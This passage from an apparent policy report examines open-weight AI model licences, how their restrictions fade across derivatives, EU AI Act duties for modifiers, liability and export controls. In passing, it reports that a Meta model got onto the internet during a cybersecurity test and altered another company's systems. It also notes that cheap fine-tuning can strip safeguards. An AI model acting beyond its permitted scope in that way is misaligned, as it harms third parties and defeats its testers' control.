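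European law has a separate database right, which protects a substantial investment in collecting material. It covers collections whose items a user can access individually, but a single weight means nothing on its own. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) warn in the United Nations University report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that weights may fit neither copyright nor the database right. They add that responsible-AI licences lack legal precedent.

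### What is left of the licence without copyright

Even without copyright protection, a licence might bind an operator as a contract. The best US precedent for developers is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). A company sold telephone listings on disc with a licence that prohibited commercial use, and a buyer put the listings online for profit. The appeals court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but still enforced the licence.

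But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Zeidenberg could not use the disc without seeing the terms on his screen. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), however, an appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that were only linked at the foot of a web page. Chae and colleagues cite *Nguyen* to show why a use policy on a developer's website may not bind people who download the weights. Some US courts also reject contract claims that are in substance copyright claims. Google defeated a lawsuit over copied song lyrics on this ground in 2022.

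Meta has done the most to get users to agree to its licence. Its Hugging Face page asks for a full legal name, date of birth and organisation, and the user has to click "I Accept". Under the licence, using the model also counts as acceptance, but this is a weaker basis for claiming agreement, since an operator may have downloaded a third party's compressed copy from a page with no form and never seen Meta's terms.

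The developer would also lose its strongest remedy. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can be copyright infringement, which makes it much easier to get a court order to stop the breach. In a contract case, the developer would normally have to prove how much the breach cost it. Moonshot could point to the fee that a cloud company should have paid, but it would struggle to prove how much it lost from a missing "Kimi K3" label.

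Even if nobody owns the weights, copyright still protects the program code that comes with them, although an operator can often run the model with other software. Trademark law still protects the names. Whether anyone owns the weights matters much less to operators of MIT or Apache models, because if nobody does, they never needed the permission the licence gives.

### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

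An operator may download a model derived from the original weights instead of the original model. The derivative's page lists whatever licence the modifier entered, or none. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the original licence's restrictions are still visible.

They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and its parent. The links included fine-tuning, adapters, compression and merging, which means combining the weights of several models. A program then searched the licence texts for restrictions on harmful uses. On a test set of 200 licences, 96% of those it flagged had such restrictions, and it flagged 91% of the licences that had them. The researchers then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original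 models with restrictions, following each line of descent for up to ten steps.

The share of descendants with visible restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, 59% would still show them after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from the public record what rules apply to each descendant. They counted a model as auditable if the record supported a verdict, even if the verdict was that the model's permissive label contradicts its parent's licence. They did not count a model if its own licence or an ancestor's was missing or unrecognised, or if it merged models with conflicting terms that could not be reconciled from the record. The auditable share was 38% after one step. It rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh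 step the "governance horizon" because the share drops below 20% there.

The first step matters more to most operators than the seventh because most derivatives are only a few steps from the original. Even after one step, the public record was inadequate for 62% of derivatives. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the program labelled a licence "unknown" if it could not identify it as either restrictive or standard permissive, and a lawyer could probably have interpreted some of those licences.

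Merging had a smaller effect. Of the merged models with both restricted and unrestricted parents, 6.6% had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% of those with only restricted parents. The difference remained after the researchers matched similar models, but they could not fully rule out that repository age explained part of it.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, where each package lists the other packages it needs in a machine-readable form. In chains that started from a package with a strict licence, average restrictiveness fell by about half at the first step and then mostly levelled off. This suggests that openness alone does not cause the loss, although the two measurements are not quite the same.

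The researchers simulated several rules Hugging Face could use to fill in missing licences. When each unlabelled model inherited a licence from its ancestors, the horizon did not move until the platform had enforced the rule on more than half of the unlabelled models. Many families have no usable licence upstream to inherit. Requiring every model to declare a licence worked better and moved the average horizon to about 20 steps at 75% enforcement. But the simulation labelled a model as restricted whenever it could not determine a licence from the model's ancestors, so a complete record could still contain wrong licences.

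Xu and colleagues stress that a missing label does not cancel the original terms. If copyright protects the weights, an operator that downloads a Llama derivative marked "MIT" may still have to follow Meta's licence, because the modifier could not grant rights it did not have. Before relying on a derivative, the operator should therefore trace it back to the original model and read each licence along the way.

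### Model cards as carriers of terms

Operators usually look for the terms on the model card, the descriptive page that accompanies the files. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 425 stated a licence, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. If copyright applies to the 75 models that stated no licence, an operator without a licence has no permission to use them.

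A model's number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms its card contained, while the identity of its developer mattered a lot. Counting keywords is a crude test, since a card can contain the word "bias" without any useful information about it. The figures for licences and use policies do not have this weakness.

Some cards are also incomplete or contradict other documents. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has published a usage policy, but the models' cards and licences do not refer to it. Most of the models use Apache 2.0, whose broad permissions leave little room for extra restrictions, so an operator has a good argument that the policy does not bind it. DeepSeek's distilled models, smaller models that it trained to imitate a larger one, come with an MIT licence, but the licences of the base models also apply.

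Chae and colleagues propose a standard card that records a model's ancestry, the source of its safety training and its observed behaviour under misuse. They would also replace Apache 2.0 with a version written for models that incorporates the use policy. This would help operators that want to comply but can't tell what the rules are, though it would do much less about operators that ignore them.

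### Who would notice a breach?

The best-documented dispute involved a public product, a model called Composer 2, which the programming-tool company Cursor launched in March 2026 without naming the model underneath. After reports that it was Kimi K2.5, a Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. K2.5's licence required large products to display the name Kimi K2.5, so Cursor appeared as if it might be in breach. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, then congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison reproduced, and said Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. The post did not mention the display clause, and outsiders cannot tell whether the partnership waived it.

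Outsiders could raise the question because anyone could use Composer 2. If the pump manufacturer broke its licence, nobody outside the company would see the model. Tests can sometimes identify which model another was derived from, but the tester needs the derived model's answers or weights. None of the six licences gives the developer a right to inspect an operator's machines. Meta can terminate its licence after a breach and require the operator to delete the model, but it has no way to check that the operator did.

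A developer would most likely learn of a breach from an employee, a contractor or a careless public statement. Chae and colleagues accept that violations are hard to detect and suggest measures such as warnings when a model is downloaded, reports from users and the removal of offending models from repositories. These could reduce misuse of public derivatives but would hardly affect those that never leave the cluster. MiniMax, for instance, forbids any military use of M3 but would have little chance of finding out if an army ran it on a closed network.

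Ordinary companies have other reasons to comply. When one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers often ask which outside software the business depends on and on what terms. Large customers may ask the same before they sign a contract. An operator can prepare by saving the model's licence and those of any parent models in its model registry when it downloads the weights, because the public page may later change or disappear.

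## When does the law make a modifier responsible for the model?

A licence binds an operator only if the developer owns rights in the weights or the operator agreed to the terms, but legislation applies either way. The most detailed rules for modifiers are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Elsewhere, a modifier mainly faces older, more general law on who pays for harm.

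### Provider, deployer and downstream modifier

The Act distinguishes models from AI systems. Kimi K3 is a model, while a hospital application that uses it to summarise discharge letters, with its own user interface, system prompt and filters, is an AI system.

A model's provider is the organisation that develops it or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers inside and outside the EU. An organisation can also be the provider of a system that it builds only for its own use. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. The developer of an open-weight model is therefore normally its provider, while an operator that builds an application around the weights is both provider and deployer of the resulting system.

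The Act has no separate role for a modifier. The term "downstream modifier" comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces the obligations for general-purpose AI models and follows the guidelines when it does so.

A model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters. Its provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model has "systemic risk",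 and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The regulation postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems but did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes. In the chapter on those models, it changed only a paragraph about codes of practice.

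### What the open-source exemption covers

A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on it. If the developer is outside the EU, it does not have to appoint a representative there either. It still needs the copyright policy and the training-data summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the data used to train them.

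The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

By this formula, a model with 104 billion active parameters, the same number as Kimi K3, passes 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens of training. Developers of the largest open-weight models probably cannot rely on the exemption.

The licence also has to let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model freely, as MIT and Apache 2.0 do. The European Commission rejects licences that limit use to non-commercial purposes, cap the number of users or require a separate commercial licence for some uses. On that reading, the licences for Llama 4, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3 fail. The Commission accepts specific safety restrictions if they are proportionate to a significant risk and do not discriminate, but it is unclear whether the ban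 on medical uses in BLOOM's responsible-AI licence would pass.

Payment can disqualify a model even if its licence looks open. The Commission treats collecting personal data in exchange for access as payment, unless the data serves only to keep the model secure. Meta's download form includes a date of birth field, which could also raise the question of payment.

The exemption mainly means that operators receive less documentation from the developer. An operator that needs to document its own system may have to rely on what the developer chose to publish.

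### The one-third test

According to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but the Act does not define when this happens. The Commission considers a downstream modifier the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

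Modifiers often do not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. In that case, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not.

Suppose an operator fully fine-tunes a model with 100 billion active parameters on 1 billion tokens of its own records:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 6 × 10^20 operations.

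If the original model has systemic risk and its training compute is unknown, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 5,000 times what the operator used. The operator would need to train on about 5.6 trillion tokens to reach it. The lower fallback threshold, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is still 55 times what the operator used.

The calculation is simpler if the modifier knows how many tokens the developer trained the model on. Full fine-tuning doesn't change the number of active parameters, so that number cancels out, and the test becomes whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit is 5 trillion.

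Few modifiers will reach the threshold, given the cost of computing. An H100 card running at 40% of its theoretical speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour at Hyperstack's spot price. At that rate, the operator's fine-tuning would cost around $800, and reaching the higher fallback would cost around $4.6 million.

An earlier draft set a much stricter limit of around 3 × 10^21 operations, whatever the size of the model, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The operator in the example would have reached that limit after 5 billion tokens, and a large company might well have that much text.

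The test applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the final guidelines state explicitly that further training by or on behalf of the original developer never creates a new model. If it is unclear who made a change, for instance when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's hosted service, the Commission considers who controls the weights.

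A modifier that crosses the threshold has the ordinary duties only for what it changed. It must document the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full set of safety duties.

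An organisation that keeps the derivative on a private cluster may still have these duties. The Commission also treats a model as placed on the market if an organisation uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained a model past the threshold and used it only internally, to decide on loans, would probably be its provider.

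An organisation can become a model's provider without changing its weights. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a system for the EU market takes the developer's place as provider.

### Is compute the right measure?

However, a cheap modification can still make a model much more dangerous. Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless training data can erode a model's safeguards. A modifier could spend $800, publish a derivative that no longer refuses dangerous requests, and remain far below the threshold.

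The European Commission defends its use of compute on the grounds that it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which companies can estimate fairly easily. It set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute so that modifiers of small models would not face a stricter test than modifiers of large ones. A modifier that uses more than a third of that compute has also probably used enough new data for a copyright policy and training summary to be useful. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and may change it as the technology develops.

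For models with systemic risk, the Commission also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This seems to imply that the provider can foresee smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and should allow for them in its own risk assessment, though the Commission does not say so explicitly. That division of labour would be sensible before release, because the provider knows the model best, but afterwards the provider can do little about copies it does not control.

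A safety-based test would be hard to apply, because somebody would have to test every derivative on Hugging Face to find out whether its modifier had become a provider. People who strip out safeguards to cause harm are also unlikely to file documentation. The gap matters more for companies that openly distribute weakened models as a product, since they have something to lose from a fine.

The guidelines may leave some room to pursue modifiers who use little compute. The underlying principle covers modifications that significantly change systemic risk, compute is only an "indicative criterion", and the European Commission promises to assess each case individually. A regulator could argue that a low-compute modification meets the principle even if it falls below the compute threshold. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances,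 "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. No court has decided which reading is correct.

From 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendment prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a provider did not intend this use, the ban applies only if the system foreseeably produces such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban covers anyone who alters a model for this purpose and offers the resulting system, however little compute the change took. Whether a short fine-tuning run counts as a significant technical modification is still unsettled, and the answer could determine whether the original provider is also liable.

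### What an operator has to do

Most operators never come close to the one-third threshold, so their duties depend on what they build and how they use it.

| What the organisation does | Role | Main duties | Since or from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a finished application on its own machines | Deployer of the system | Support staff in learning about AI; disclose deepfakes | Already apply |
| Builds its own application around the weights | Provider and deployer of the system | Also tell people they are dealing with AI, unless obvious; mark synthetic output | August 2026; December 2026 for marking by older systems |
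| Uses that application for a high-risk purpose | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Also risk management, documentation, logs, human oversight | December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products |
| Fine-tunes below the threshold | No new role | No duties for the model; those for the system stay the same | n/a |
| Fine-tunes above it and places the model on the market | Provider of the modified model | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary for the changes | August 2025 |

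Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines recognise a possible exception to the marking duty for strictly technical industrial applications whose output reaches only a few professionals and stays inside the company. The pump manufacturer's maintenance assistant might qualify.

High-risk purposes include many decisions about employment, education and access to essential services. At the bank with five adapters, the lending application is high-risk if it assesses whether individuals are creditworthy. The Act expressly excludes fraud detection from that category, and an application that helps staff reset passwords is unlikely to qualify either. The operator's duties can therefore differ between applications that share the same weights, so it has to classify each one separately.

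Small differences in design can also affect whether a system is high-risk. Mayer Brown describes draft guidance under which a tool that writes job descriptions could be exempt if a person chooses the qualifications, but would be high-risk if the tool chooses them. The draft also treats a broadly applicable system as high-risk if its provider does not exclude high-risk uses. An operator that offers all its staff a general chatbot should therefore state in the instructions which uses are forbidden.

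Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider, and so responsible for it, even if it does no training. The same happens if a company puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give technical access, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

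Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. This requirement seems hard to apply to an operator that downloaded weights from a public page and has never spoken to the developer. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

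If a system is already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, its operator only has to follow them after significantly changing the system's design. Replacing the base model could well count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

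A recall could not retrieve the copies on private clusters. An operator that stays below the one-third threshold is not the model's provider, so the Commission's powers over models do not apply to it. National authorities supervise most operators' systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises a system only in special cases, mainly when the same company or group develops both the model and the system, or when the system is part of a very large online platform.

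Providers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice. Those that do not follow one should expect more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

### US state laws and Chinese rules

The main US state laws on frontier models target large developers. As Chae and colleagues note, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Developers of such models must publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

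California counts later fine-tuning towards the total of 10^26 operations, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute. This appears to exclude an operator that spends 6 × 10^20 operations on somebody else's model. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made a modifier responsible for a new model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result would have remained a derivative of the original developer's model.

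New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed also covered models trained on the outputs of a frontier model, if the training cost more than $5 million. Amendments agreed with the governor then moved the law closer to California's. Neither state's law lets an injured person sue for a breach.

China regulates the service rather than the act of modification. Its 2023 interim measures apply to organisations that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. The provider is responsible for the content its service produces, even if another company trained the model. If it finds illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. A company that fine-tunes GLM for a public chatbot is therefore responsible for the chatbot's answers, but a factory that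 uses the same model only for its own engineers is outside the measures.

The measures are less clear about someone who publishes modified weights without running a service. Tse and colleagues cite a Chinese standards body's non-binding recommendation to make security obligations clearer for open-source developers. Courts can also apply ordinary law. In 2024, a Hangzhou court held a platform partly responsible for copyright infringement after its users trained and shared adapters that reproduced the character Ultraman.

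### Who pays when a modified model causes harm?

None of these regulations determines whether a person injured by a derivative model can get compensation, or from whom. The European Commission says its guidelines do not apply to liability, so an operator below the one-third threshold can still lose a lawsuit.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, including software, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules do not set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee,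 and creates or increases a danger. Fine-tuning a model could meet that test, even if the run costs only $800.

A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product that it did not affect. This is harder to prove for a fine-tuned model than for a car with new brakes, because full fine-tuning can change every weight. An operator that used an adapter can prove it more easily, since it can run the base model with and without the adapter and check whether the fault appears both times.

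The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption probably covers a hobbyist who shares an adapter, but it may not cover a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service. Lawyers can also dispute whether a file of weights is software. A company that builds free software into a commercial product remains liable for the product.

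In the United States, an injured person can usually sue for negligence, but must show that the defendant's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Many states also have strict liability for defective products. Older cases about machines suggest how courts might treat modified models. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because the factory had substantially altered a machine that was safe when sold.

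The same court limited that protection in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn users about the danger of removing it. By analogy, a developer might not be liable for the design of a model whose safeguards someone else trained away, but might have to warn that fine-tuning can weaken them. The analogy is imperfect because missing safeguards are harder to see in a set of weights than a missing guard is on a grinder, but that difference arguably strengthens the case for a warning.

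Courts have only begun to consider liability for language models. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app, and against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never decided whether either company was liable. The case did not involve an open-weight model, and Google was allegedly much more involved in building the product than a developer is when a stranger downloads its weights.

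The operator is usually the easiest defendant to find and blame, because it chose the model, deployed it and could have tested it. The case may depend on its records, because under the EU directive a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. An operator that kept the original weights, each adapter and its test results can at least try to show where the fault came from.

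## Can governments restrict weights, before or after they are public?

Liability rules mostly take effect after somebody has suffered harm. A government can also try to stop people from getting dangerous weights, but its chances depend heavily on whether the weights are already public. Before publication, the developer holds the files, and a single order can cover all of them. Afterwards, thousands of operators may have copies, and nobody has a complete list. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

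| Where a state acts | What it can do | Effect on copies already on private clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Require a licence or safety test before release | None |
| Repositories | Order a takedown; demand download records | Copies survive, but the records may identify some operators |
| Cross-border transfer | Require registration or a licence to send weights abroad | None, though new versions may stop arriving |
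| Cloud hosting | Forbid companies to host the model | Can shut down copies on rented machines, if the host knows what they run |
| Chips | License sales and remote use of accelerators | Copies keep running, but new hardware is harder to get |
| Dealings with the developer | Ban payments and contracts | Copies keep running without paid support |
| Use | Ban the model, or exclude its users from government contracts | Covers every copy in law, but somebody has to find it |

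### Stopping publication

In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The requirement did not apply to published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion because it leaves most open development outside the controls. Two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes the requirement as still unenforced in 2026.

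The exclusion follows a general principle of US export law, which does not control information that anyone can freely obtain. The principle has exceptions. For example, the Commerce Department requires a licence to post certain computer files for making guns, so it could try to write a similar exception for weights.

On 12 June 2026, the department instead sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two of its Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were US citizens, so it disabled both models worldwide. It could do this only because it had never published their weights. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the government allowed a limited set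 of vetted users to access Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

It is unclear whether the order was lawful. The weights never left Anthropic's control, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. According to Lawfare, export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of US online software, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. Anthropic did not challenge the order, so no court has ruled on whether it was lawful.

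A US ban on publishing weights would also have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The nearest precedents concern software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption programs online despite export controls, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

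Weights seem closer to the DVD program than to the professor's code, since people publish them mainly so that others can run them. Americans also have some right to receive speech from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it. American users might therefore challenge a ban on downloading Chinese weights, even though the Chinese developer has no such rights.

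Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme, whatever the courts decide about weights. These could include the protections from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case that required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. The June letter would have fallen well short of these requirements.

A government can also test models before release without licensing them. The US does this through a voluntary review, which apparently excludes open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, and objects to it using an example from Meta. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake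 and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version and could not withdraw them afterwards, so it would be odd to test that version less thoroughly.

The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 does not obviously fill this gap. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, a list that does not mention open weights. Meta and Nvidia signed and both publish weights, so their auditors might examine how they decide on a release, but operators have not signed the accord.

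### Repositories and cloud companies

After publication, a government can act through the companies that distribute or host the files. The US could order Hugging Face to take down a model, and proposals in Washington would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. A government could also demand the site's download records to look for operators, but it would miss anyone who got the files from another site, such as Alibaba's Chinese repository, ModelScope.

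MacCarthy thinks a ban could still work because users need somewhere to get the weights and somewhere to run them, and US law covers Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A ban would push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would not look for it. But MacCarthy also quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

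The hardware figures give MacCarthy some support, at least for the largest models. Kimi K3 needs about fourteen H200 cards, which few criminals own, so most would have to rent them. But GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking, is much smaller. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 320 GB, or about 384 GB with working memory, so the model fits on one server with eight H100 cards, which has 640 GB and costs about $16 an hour at Hyperstack's spot price.

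A cloud company that sells access to GLM-5.3 can obey a ban because it knows which model it is selling, but one that rents out whole servers may not know what its customers run on them. To enforce a ban on rented servers, a government would have to make the cloud company check its customers' identities or inspect their machines. Inspection would be unwelcome to customers such as hospitals and banks, which are drawn to private infrastructure by its confidentiality. Cloud companies also have no control over servers that operators own.

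### China's draft controls

China has proposed controlling the transfer of models abroad. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of export controls. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover deploying a model overseas if it contains restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of a model through an app, website or API. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

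The Chinese draft allows access but regulates the movement of the technology. The June letter did nearly the reverse, as the US controlled access to a hosted model although its weights stayed in place. Neither measure restricts published weights.

China's prohibitions look narrow. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they include the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work. A general-purpose model that a company wants to publish would more likely fall in the restricted category, if the controls cover it at all.

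Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared, although the rest of it is only a proposal. Six days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed their open-source release and overseas licensing (Yicai, *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用*, 2026). This suggests that the authorities count publishing new weights as a transfer that a developer has to register. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account as saying that AI companies can carry on commercially "as usual". *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so its registration did not open a closed market.

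The catalogue was still a draft on 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The public consultation ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The draft has not stopped new releases, as Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November.

Even strict controls would not affect a hospital that already runs a Chinese model until the next version, or the fix for a known fault, failed to arrive. This could happen. AsiaOne also cites a July Reuters report that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

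### Chips

Chip controls can slow the training of new models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) concluded that US controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies but did not stop DeepSeek from releasing highly competitive open-weight models, partly because developers have found ways to train and run models with less computation.

Chinese companies had also been renting restricted chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent. The rule also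 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers.

The rule will affect some private clusters. A Chinese-owned manufacturer that leases servers in Malaysia may lose them, whichever model it runs. A Thai hospital can keep using its H200s, but someone will have to get a licence before it can add more. A US bank running Kimi K3 is unaffected. The rule depends on who uses the chips and where, so it cannot separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

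### Dealings with the developer, and bans on use

A government can also make it illegal to do business with a developer. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts what companies may send to a listed organisation but generally does not prohibit downloading what that organisation publishes. I therefore think *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) overstates the list's effect when it suggests that listing these laboratories would effectively block American access to their technology. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face, a US company, still used Z.AI's GLM 5.2 to investigate its break-in.

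*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October 2026, the US had not listed any company for distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The Treasury Secretary has said sanctions are "on the table". Sanctions could prohibit payments and contracts, including the agreements that Kimi K3's licence requires from large hosts. However, the main US sanctions law exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and no court has decided whether weights count.

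The US could go further and ban the use of a model. In 2024, the Commerce Department banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling its software or sending updates to US customers, but did not penalise customers who kept using the copies they had. Antivirus software soon becomes nearly useless without updates, so most customers had to switch anyway. An open-weight model works just as well without updates, so a similar ban would give operators little reason to stop using it.

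Purchasing rules have more practical force. A government can refuse to use certain models and require its contractors to do the same, and Zhou reports that Washington is moving towards such bans. A contractor that hid a forbidden model could lose its contracts, and an employee might report it. To comply, a contractor also has to know which models it is running. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, points out that people can rename a model, adapt it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

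### The case for restriction

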